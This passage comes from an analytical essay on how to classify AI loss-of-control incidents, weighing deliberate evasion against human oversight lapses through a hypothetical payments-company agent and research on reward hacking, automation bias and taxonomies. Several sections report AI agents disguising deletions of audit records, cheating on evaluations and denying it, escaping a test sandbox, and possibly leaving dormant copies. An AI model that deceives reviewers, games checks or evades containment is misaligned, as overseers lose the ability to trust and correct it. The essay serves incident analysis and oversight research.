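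Every scenario has the same score on both scales because Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence and used the same cost estimate for both. They convert a cost in dollars to a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores about 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. For now, the taxonomy in effect ranks scenarios by cost, and its graph can't show an event that is severe but easy to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores could differ and list such cases as a topic for future research.

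Putting risks with different causes in one category still allows fine distinctions by degree. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the same work, recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each degree. It warns that treating the degrees alike could lead people to overreact to minor failures and under-prepare for serious ones.

Stix and colleagues argue that society enters a "state of vulnerability" once an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a Bounded or Strict event. After that, a trigger is enough to set one off. The trigger can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system that isn't misaligned stops working as intended. Their example is a glitch in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain very rare string meant, the model explained the word "distribute".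 Stix and colleagues argue that such faults would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and that nobody could prove in advance that none would occur. A plan that covered only misaligned systems would not address these malfunctions.

Stix and colleagues' taxonomy merges less than it first seems to. Its two triggers are misalignment and pure malfunction, which is a fault in the AI system, so neither covers oversight lapses. Human error contributes earlier, to the state of vulnerability, when people misjudge a system or competitive pressure leads them to give it more access than is safe. Stix and colleagues think a loss of control is implausible without some malfunction. If a company approved its agents' work unread for years and the agents behaved well throughout, it would be vulnerable but would not yet have lost control. They also leave gradual human disempowerment out of scope because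 it is so uncertain. Their taxonomy is therefore weak support for treating a long oversight lapse as a loss of control in its own right.

Their practical advice is better support. Experts don't agree on which capabilities and tendencies would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or at what level these become dangerous. Stix and colleagues recommend working around the problem by limiting three things outside the system:

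- Deployment context is what the system is for and where it operates. An AI system that transcribes archive documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps to select targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances. A system might have access to a social media site in order to read posts, for instance, without permission to publish any.

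For each affordance, a deployer should ask whether the task requires it, what actions it would make possible and what harm those actions could do. The deployer should then grant only the permissions the task needs. At the payments company, the agent needs access to the databases to keep the nightly job within its storage limit, but it probably doesn't need permission to delete audit records. The company could have withheld that permission without working out how a bad deletion might happen, and the reviewer would then never have received either request.

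The cause does affect how long such limits last. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to plan for future systems that manipulate people into granting more access, and they think advanced systems might eventually get around the limits entirely. They also expect commercial pressure to loosen the limits, which can happen without any evasion.

A harder problem for this approach is that nobody can tell from a severity grade what to fix. The two deletions did the same damage, so they get the same grade. The grade may also hide how worrying an event is. Stix and colleagues suggest that some Deviations could be early warnings of much worse events, but leave open how to recognise them. Looking at the cause seems an obvious way to start. An agent that disguises one deletion might later disguise the deletion of something more valuable. An unread queue is also a warning, but of a different problem, since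 any bad request could get through it, honest or not.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

When an AI system starts to do damage, the people who have to stop it may not know for hours or days whether it is working against them. To show that an agent misled its reviewer on purpose, investigators have to rerun the task under changed conditions, and they can hardly do that while the damage continues. A response team with separate plans for evasion and for lapses would have to choose between them before it knew which applied. This argument is plausible, but it is based on how such investigations work rather than on a record of past emergencies.

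Delay is also dangerous in itself. Carlucci and colleagues count stopping an agent too late as an unsafe control action, and trace it to slow decision procedures and late feedback. OpenAI reports that humans review flagged activity about 30 minutes after an internal coding agent finishes. A team that also waited to diagnose the cause would respond even later.

Much of the containment plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* would work even if responders didn't know why an incident began. The plan is meant for catastrophes, and it cuts off what an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and electrical power. A hostile system needs these as much as a malfunctioning one does. The paper sorts incidents into three classes by severity. Class 0 calls for no serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, Class 1 for significant restrictions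 and Class 2 for widespread emergency shutdown. The paper recommends moving up a class only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the stronger measures would do. Responders can apply that rule, at least approximately, without knowing the cause.

Yet the paper separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, which arise from causes such as over-dependence or automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. It assigns different measures to each.

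| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying another AI system against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
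| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

The measures for accidents are circuit breakers. They trip automatically, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a rapid fall in prices, and people can reset them quickly. The measures for adversaries escalate step by step, with higher authorities approving the more drastic ones, and each stays in place until responders verify that the threat is over. The paper's reason for the split is that an adversary adapts to whatever responders do, whereas an accident stops once they disconnect the systems driving it.

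The paper doesn't explain how responders would tell which kind of incident they were facing. Detection and verification are outside its scope, though it says that recognising the difference is very important. It also describes accidents in which many AI systems reinforce one another's behaviour and together look like an adversary, although none of them has an adversarial strategy. A response team with two plans could therefore have no way to choose between them, so one plan is probably more useful in the first hours. One plan also seems feasible, because the mildest measures, isolating a system and confining it to a sandbox, are much the same.

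The plans diverge when responders want to switch systems back on. After an accident, they may only have to disable whatever mechanism caused it. A hostile system could have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, and if responders lift the containment without removing them, the incident could begin again. Treating an accident as an attack, however, keeps services offline for longer than necessary. The payments company could suspend its agent's access within minutes of either deletion, but somebody would have to find out which one had happened before restoring it.

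Slow losses of control don't fit the argument well, because they have no first hours. In what the paper calls "slow capture", people depend on AI more and more over years while their own skills and oversight decay. The paper classes this as accidental and so assigns it circuit breakers. If the payments company's staff could no longer run the databases themselves, a breaker that cut off the agents would leave nobody able to run them.

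Even where one response plan is enough, one prevention plan may not be. To prevent another disguised deletion, the payments company could make the approval screen show the full script, but that wouldn't help if a reviewer approves requests without reading the screen.

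## The case for separate categories

Splitters argue that the two deletions call for different changes. If the payments company halved its reviewers' workload, the reviewer in the plain-view deletion might read the next request before approving it. The reviewer in the disguised deletion had read the request, so more time would have made little difference. Replacing the company's agent with one that described its work accurately would probably prevent another disguised deletion but not another plain-view one.

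These examples illustrate a general claim that lapses depend mostly on people and their working conditions, while evasion depends mostly on the AI system. Researchers can test the claim about lapses by keeping the AI output the same and varying the reviewers or their conditions, and the claim about evasion by giving different AI systems the same task. The evidence on lapses is more direct, because comparisons between AI systems have mostly measured cheating, which only partly overlaps with evasion.

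### How oversight lapses arise

If the reviewer handles 400 approvals in an eight-hour shift with no breaks, each one gets 72 seconds. People can get a lot wrong at that pace even when they try. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the second safety report cites, describes an experiment with 2,784 participants. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each item that counted towards their score and misjudged about a third of the items.

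Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, without any AI, so that they could control exactly which ones were wrong. They randomly varied three conditions, which made eight groups:

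- Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Only the requirement to enter the right figure clearly changed people's answers, and its effect was small. Participants who had to do this rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. They were 68% accurate overall, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for factors such as age, attitudes and time spent. Accuracy scores count both kinds of mistake equally, but someone who approves deletions should worry more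 about letting a bad one through. An agent can resubmit a wrongly refused request, while deleted records may be gone for good.

Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make participants more careful, and the bonus didn't make them more accurate. The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which a bonus can't help people spot if they don't know the rules. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, although something else about the sceptics might explain this.

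Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many mistakes came from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the task. The splitters can still use the result, because every group judged the same seven suggestions and nothing was trying to make anyone accept a wrong figure. The differences between groups could only come from the people, the form they had to fill in and what they had seen beforehand.

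Other research suggests that automation bias depends a lot on who is checking. Of the studies compared in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not, and all four of those had recruited experts to do tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result, like Beck and colleagues' participants, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work. The payments company's reviewer might therefore do better than an online worker, at least when the reviewer has time to read.

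Reviewers also become worse at spotting problems when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared if people could take back their last answer. Much of it seems to have come from the habit of pressing the same key, which could also affect reviewers who click "approve" hundreds of times a shift and can't undo it.

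Something similar happens to people who supervise AI agents. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early in one. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late refusal rates come from different people, who may have differed in other ways. Still, the most likely explanation for the drop is that the later testers had already approved more harmless prompts.

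Loss of skill takes longer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for spotting adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. The researchers compared only examinations done without the aid. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

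The "6%" in the second safety report is a fall of six percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports this as a fall of about 21% from the doctors' starting level. The six-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study didn't assign doctors to the two periods at random, so something other than the aid may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the aid arrived, so the doctors may have done worse because they were busier. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right before it could fix the problem. But both explanations are about the doctors and their working conditions, and the aid wasn't running during the examinations that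 got worse.

### What deliberate evasion looks like

Weak oversight doesn't explain why an agent would call audit records "temporary cache files". An overworked reviewer may miss a false description but doesn't cause the agent to write one. The best way to tell evasion from a labelling mistake is to look at how the agent responds to supervision.

One sign of deliberate evasion is that the agent breaks the rules more often when it can tell that nobody is watching. An investigator can check this by rerunning the task with and without a monitor. A difference isn't conclusive, because the agent might assume the monitored version is a different job with stricter rules.

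Another sign of deliberate evasion is that the agent looks for a different forbidden route when someone closes the one it was using. An agent that stumbled into a shortcut by accident has no particular reason to look for a replacement. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating had shifted away from looking up answers and towards other prohibited means.

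That resembles switching but doesn't prove it. The figures combine many models, and the warnings may simply have discouraged one kind of cheating more than another. A warning also leaves the shortcut available. Observing one model on one task after blocking its usual shortcut would provide better evidence.

Concealment is the easiest sign to find in real incidents, because it often leaves a record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and on what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions, and found elements of both in 25 cases. Other readers may dispute METR's judgement that the agents acted deliberately, and because METR selected cases on that basis, the catalogue doesn't show how often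 agents deceive people in general.

A model's silence about cheating is weaker evidence of deliberate evasion than an active cover-up. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that models failed to flag what they had done, and that most would not admit to any wrongdoing when asked afterwards. A model might leave a shortcut out of its report to hide it, or because it writes poor reports. A denial is more suspicious, but a model that had misread the rules would also deny breaking them. CyberScoop reported that models often defended their cheating as acceptable when users challenged them, which would be unusual if they were trying to hide it.

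### Changing the model and keeping the setting fixed

These signs help to establish what a system did, but not why one system does it and another doesn't. The best way to find out is to put different models in the same situation. If their behaviour differs, something about the models must explain the difference.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has done this for reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring but defeats the task's purpose. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results, with rates from 0.8% to 62.8%.

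| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is unreliable because the results are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. But neither problem explains why one model cheated almost 80 times as often as another in the same scenarios. Tired reviewers and badly designed approval screens can't explain it either, because those didn't vary from model to model.

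The differences could come from ability, since an agent can't exploit a loophole that it fails to find. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained two models on examples of exploits and then tested them on new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. When nobody asked, one model still used exploits in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to cheat, but one was much more inclined to. CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers also found that cheating didn't track capability, and that they suspect it comes from how developers train and align their models.

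AISI's comparison shows a much smaller spread than Gray Swan's. The Next Web reports that, over 475 runs each, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The differences among the OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. The results don't conflict with Gray Swan's, because all four models come from the two companies whose latest models did best in its tests. But they suggest that the choice of model matters less within some groups than the extremes of Gray Swan's list imply.

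Gray Swan's comparison also doesn't show that the cause lies only in the model. It explains why models differ from one another, but the setting could still affect them all. In scenarios without loopholes, every model would presumably score zero. Kouremetis's strictest warnings reduced cheating by about three quarters without any change to the models, although they increased it in a few models. Splitters can still fairly say that people's vigilance isn't needed to explain the differences between models.

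A bigger limitation is that cheating isn't the same as evading control, even though Gray Swan lists its results under "loss of control". An agent can take an illegitimate shortcut to its goal without working against the people who supervise it. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario, similar to the audit-record story, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent crossed a boundary, but it may have skipped the report out of carelessness. To call this evasion, an investigator would need to show that the agent skips reports more often when a report would get it stopped.

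An agent could also evade control without cheating, for example by doing its assigned work properly while making itself harder to shut down. A low score on Gray Swan's test is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't evade control.

The two overlap when an agent cheats something that supervises it. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer as reward hacking, and an automatic scorer may be the only thing checking an agent's work. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were also looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer, and may have escaped only to get a better score.

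Gray Swan's results indirectly support separate categories by showing that a tendency closely related to evasion varies greatly between models in identical settings. A direct test would measure how often each model tried to evade a supervisor when it had something to gain by doing so.

### Errors, violations and adversaries

In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, made a similar distinction in human behaviour between errors and violations. Someone who makes an error means to do the right thing but fails, for instance by forgetting a step or choosing a bad plan, while someone who commits a violation knowingly departs from a rule. Reason traced errors to how people handle information, and violations to their motives, attitudes and the behaviour that those around them accept.

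In the same year, Reason and colleagues published a survey of 520 drivers on how often they did various unsafe things. Errors and violations formed separate statistical groups. Violations declined with age, but errors didn't, and men reported more violations than women. The drivers were reporting on themselves, so the figures may partly reflect what they were willing to admit. Even so, people who favour separate categories expect a similar pattern in AI, with two kinds of behaviour that can lead to the same harm but vary with different factors.

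Reason's distinction between errors and violations doesn't exactly match the one between lapses and evasion, though, because oversight lapses include both errors and violations. A reviewer who misreads a description makes an error, while one who clicks "approve" without reading it, knowing that company rules require a proper check, commits a violation. Reason was also clear that most violations aren't sabotage, and people often cut corners because they have too much to do. Anyone who uses Reason's distinction to argue for separate categories should probably split the lapses as well.

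Engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety engineering deals with unintended harm, and security engineering deals with harm from an adversary, who can adapt to the protections. Evasion is a security problem in this sense, even though the adversary is a product that the company chose to install.

Reviewing more requests reduces ordinary oversight failures but may not reduce deliberate evasion. Suppose reviewers read one in ten of an agent's requests, chosen at random, and refuse every bad one they read. If the agent isn't trying to get past them, about 90% of its bad requests will succeed, and doubling the number they read lowers this to 80%. But an evasive agent that can tell which requests the reviewers will read can save its bad requests for the others. All of its bad requests then succeed, even if the reviewers read twice as many.

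With an ordinary faulty agent, the company can assume that *b* depends on the agent and *m* mainly on the company's reviewers. An evasive agent affects both, so the reviewers' past success rate is a poor guide to how they will do next month, especially if the company has just switched to a more capable agent.

### Whether both share a root

Supporters of a single category can reply that the two failures often have the same cause. A company racing its competitors may cut the number of reviewers and also rush the training of its agent. Overworked people then supervise an agent that cheats. On this view, people who classify the reviewers' mistakes and the agent's deceptions separately will keep responding to each kind of failure without addressing the commercial pressure behind both.

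But two problems can share a distant cause and still have different immediate causes. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors still diagnose and treat them separately. A health ministry planning a campaign against smoking can add the cases together, and a regulator deciding whether to slow the release of new models might likewise want one total for evasion and oversight failures. It wouldn't help the payments company, which can't do much about competition in the AI industry but can hire another reviewer or stop using an agent.

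Commercial pressure also seems too general to explain much of the variation between models. Google developed both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but one cheated in 8.0% of runs and the other in 62.8%. Perhaps Google was in more of a hurry with one than with the other. Even then, the hurry could only affect the model's behavior by changing how Google trained it, and splitters want people to record that more direct cause.

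A more difficult version of the objection is that oversight lapses cause evasion. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing checks. If a check has a loophole that nobody notices, the training rewards models for exploiting it. Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The cause "inside the model" would then result from a lapse by the developer's staff months earlier.

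Splitters can accept this without giving up their categories. By the time the payments company installs the agent, the tendency to cheat is part of the model, and careful review by the company won't remove it. The developer can repair the faulty check, but it would also have to retrain or replace the models that learned from it. But the example does show a weakness in a system with only two labels. If the company files the disguised deletion only under "evasion", its report will leave out the developer's lapse that led to it.

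## The case for recording several attributes of each incident

The payments company could keep a record of the developer's lapse if its reports had a separate entry for each thing that went wrong. Under attribute coding, the company would record that the agent described the disguised deletion falsely, that the approval screen didn't display the script, and that the reviewer read what it did display. If investigators later traced the agent's behaviour to a faulty check in training, they would add that too. Security teams already record breaches in a similar way, using a scheme called VERIS.

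On this view, people need to choose between one category and two only when they count incidents, not when they record them. From the same records, someone who favors one category can count every incident in which a human check should have stopped the system and didn't, and someone who favors two can count only those in which the system worked against the check.

### Cause and harm in the AI Risk Repository

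The best-known scheme of this kind classifies descriptions of risks rather than incidents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Some frameworks sorted risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. The researchers found it hard to fit both into one scheme, so they built two taxonomies and applied both to the same risks.

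Their causal taxonomy has three fields, and a coder picks exactly one value in each:

- Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent is whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each field also has an "other" value. In the entity field, it covers risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, or whose source is ambiguous or unstated. The separate domain taxonomy sorts risks by hazard and harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as privacy, misinformation and fraud.

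An early draft had a field called "cause", but the coders found it too broad because it also seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with a field for who acted. This slightly supports the third position, since the coders found it easier to answer a narrow question than a general one about what caused a risk.

About 86% of the risks were described in enough detail to classify under the causal taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of these to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (percentages are rounded). They coded 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

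These percentages measure how often people write about risks, not how often the risks occur. If ten frameworks mention a risk, it counts ten times, however unlikely it is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't capture likelihood or severity, yet they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. A regulator can infer from the shares that both kinds of measure have something to address, but not how much effort each deserves.

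None of the 24 subdomains is called "loss of control". Deliberate evasion belongs mainly in subdomain 7.1, which covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals. Ordinary oversight failures are spread over three subdomains in two other domains. The table shows how Slattery and colleagues coded the risks in each.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
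| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 74% | 18% | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 23% | 32% | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 28% | 3% | 53% | 43% |

The most common combination in 7.1 is an AI system acting intentionally, at 51%. In 5.1 and 6.5 it is a human acting unintentionally, at 38% and 34% respectively. Splitters would predict roughly this pattern, but it is partly true by definition, because a risk belongs in 7.1 only if its description says that an AI system has goals of its own.

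Subdomain 5.2, which includes people handing key decisions to AI systems, is the exception. The years of unread approvals at the payments company would probably go there. Half of its risks have "other" as the entity, and in 35% both entity and intent are "other". People who write about these risks often don't say who causes them, or describe something people and AI systems do together. A scheme with only two categories would have to put each of these cases in one or the other.

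Oversight lapses fit only loosely into subdomains 5.1 and 6.5. Subdomain 5.1 also covers people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and 6.5 is mostly about regulators who can't keep up with the technology. A lapse by a reviewer with 400 approvals to get through doesn't quite belong in either.

### Seven attributes for one deletion

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven fields, which the paper calls dimensions. The paper applies them to six large-scale risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but they also work, more or less, for a small incident. The two deletions might look like this:

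| Dimension | What it separates | Disguised deletion | Plain-view deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Deliberate acts from accidents | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something unwanted from AI failing at something wanted | Competent | Unclear |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or a combination | AI | Combination |
| Polarity | One agent from interactions among several | Single agent | Single agent |
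| Linearity | A direct chain of causes from feedback in a complex system | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved from harm to third parties | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Direct effects from knock-on effects | First-order | First-order |

The competency of the agent in the plain-view deletion is unclear because it did exactly what it said it would do but may not have understood that the records mattered. The rest of the coding works quite well. The last four rows are the same for both deletions, as the lumpers argue, while the splitters base their case on the first three.

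The scheme has no field for which check failed, so these entries wouldn't show that one reviewer saw a false description and the other didn't read a true one. The company would need at least one more field. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public incidents involving AI agents, partly addresses this by requiring fields about the agent's mechanism.

Chin lists safeguards beside each value, so that a safety team can look up measures for a risk it has never seen. The safeguards for unintentional risks include better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures. For risks from a combination of humans and AI, Chin suggests frameworks for how the two should work together. Both sets of safeguards seem reasonable for the plain-view deletion.

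Looking up the disguised deletion by intent leads to the wrong safeguards. Chin's safeguards for intentional risks include checking customers' identities and trying to detect malicious use, because "intentional" there refers to a person misusing AI. Checking the payments company's identity wouldn't stop its agent from writing false descriptions. The entry under entity is more useful, since its measures for AI include more visibility into what agents do. A safety team therefore has to read the two fields together.

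Chin's codes for loss of control don't match evasion and lapses exactly either. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, but it comes from many agents interacting as AI spreads through society, not from one inattentive reviewer. Chin codes intent for sudden loss of control as "variable", reasoning that an AI system needs only enough competence to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Anyone using a scheme with an evasion category would have to decide whether such a system was working against human control or was merely indifferent to it.

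The coding is also hard to do consistently. When discussing gradual loss of control, Chin codes competency and order as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". This may be a slip. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

A list of attributes leaves out the order of events, so Chin also maps each risk as a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For either deletion, the hazard would be an agent that can delete audit records, the event would be the approval, and the consequence would be the missing records. The pathway shows where the company could intervene, before or after the approval.

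### What makes a taxonomy useful

Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computers, have worked out general criteria for classification schemes. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that nearly a third had relied on intuition. They offered a formal definition instead. A taxonomy T is a set of n dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics:

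T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here Dᵢ is a dimension, such as intent, and Cᵢⱼ is one of its kᵢ characteristics, such as "unintentional". Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics can't overlap and must together cover every case.

Nickerson and colleagues add five conditions for a taxonomy to be useful:

- It is concise enough for people to understand and apply.
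- It is robust, meaning that it has enough dimensions and characteristics to tell the objects apart.
- It is comprehensive, so it can classify every known object of the relevant kind.
- It is extendible when new kinds of object appear.
- It is explanatory, so that knowing where an object sits tells people something useful about it without describing every detail.

A single category for evasion and lapses is as concise as possible, but it isn't a taxonomy of control failures under this definition, which requires each dimension to have at least two characteristics. It can still be one value in a larger taxonomy of AI risks, alongside values such as misuse. People who prefer a single category can also add a dimension unrelated to cause, as Stix and colleagues did with their three degrees of severity.

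Two categories are the formal minimum for a taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues write that a taxonomy with one dimension and two characteristics "would not usually be useful", because it can't tell enough objects apart. Some incidents also don't fit the rule that each must have exactly one characteristic. If the agent disguises a deletion and the reviewer wouldn't have read the description anyway, both labels apply. If the agent mislabels the files by mistake and a careful reviewer believes the label, neither category applies. Splitters can add a category for malfunctions to cover the second incident, but the first would still fit two categories.

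Recording several attributes of each incident is the most robust option and is easy to extend, but it is less concise. Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven dimensions, plus or minus two, as a possible limit. Chin's scheme is within that range, but a company that added a field after every incident would soon exceed it.

Nickerson and colleagues recommend settling the purpose first and including only characteristics that follow from it. For example, classifying computers by processing power calls for recording memory, but classifying them by how people use them calls for recording the user interface. If the payments company wants to decide whether to keep its agent, it needs fields about what the agent does when reviewers can and can't see its commands. The length of the reviewers' shifts matters for a different decision. The five conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Nickerson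 and colleagues admit that the only general test they can offer is whether people use the taxonomy.

Slattery and colleagues describe a problem that these conditions don't cover, which psychologists call the jingle-jangle fallacy. People use one name for different things (jingle) or different names for the same thing (jangle). "Privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. "Loss of control" is a clear case of jingle, because some texts include overworked reviewers in it and others don't. Separate categories would help with that particular name.

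Recording several attributes can still cause confusion if the field names are ambiguous, as when "intent" could mean the AI's or a person's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, has a field called "probable level of intent", which lists 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 that were deliberate or expected. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview*, which applies the repository's causal taxonomy to the same database, classifies about half of all reported incidents as intentional. The two figures cover different sets of incidents, so they needn't conflict. But someone worried about evasive AI could easily misread the second figure, because the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, and much of the intent probably belongs to people who use AI to deceive other people. Only incidents coded as both "AI" and "intentional" would bear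 on evasion.

### Costs and replies

The most obvious drawback of recording several attributes is the labour involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents in the database had codes from a detailed harm taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two years later the database held 1,366 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that most of the reports still had only basic information, because the more detailed fields were optional and editors filled them in inconsistently.

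Language models can now do much of this work. The company Arcola AI has used one to code every incident in the database for cause, domain and severity of harm, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* covers them all. Nobody yet knows how accurate the codes are. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the model's ratings with the consensus of human experts on 10 incidents. The researchers plan a larger study.

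A fast coder also can't supply facts that nobody reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports, while developers hold the documentation needed to find more precise causes. If an article about the audit records didn't mention the hidden script, a person or model coding the agent's intent would have to guess or enter "unknown". This is less of a problem for the company, which has the logs.

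Another drawback is that many combinations of attributes contain few cases. The repository's causal taxonomy has 27 possible combinations. Two of them, humans causing harm intentionally after deployment and AI causing it unintentionally after deployment, account for 32% of the coded risks, while seven combinations have less than 2% each. Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, even without counting "variable" as a value. If the 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database were spread evenly over those, each combination would have about seven.

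Analysts rarely need every field, though, and can ignore those that don't matter for their question. Nickerson and colleagues require at least one object for every characteristic, but not for every combination of characteristics. They even find gaps useful, because a gap can point to something that doesn't exist yet. In a safety database, a combination with no incidents might be impossible, or it might be a kind of failure that nobody has noticed.

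Legislators may find a table of attributes frustrating because they want to know how many losses of control there were last year, and the table doesn't give them a single total. A total is easy to calculate once somebody decides which combinations of attributes count, but that decision reopens the dispute over whether deliberate evasion and oversight failures belong in one category. If people later change their minds, they can recount from the same records.

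The law may still need a single definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that inconsistent definitions cause friction, because a definition determines what companies must do. Several taxonomies can coexist more easily, since they are used to answer different questions about the same incident. A legislature could therefore set one trigger for reporting and let the report contain many fields.

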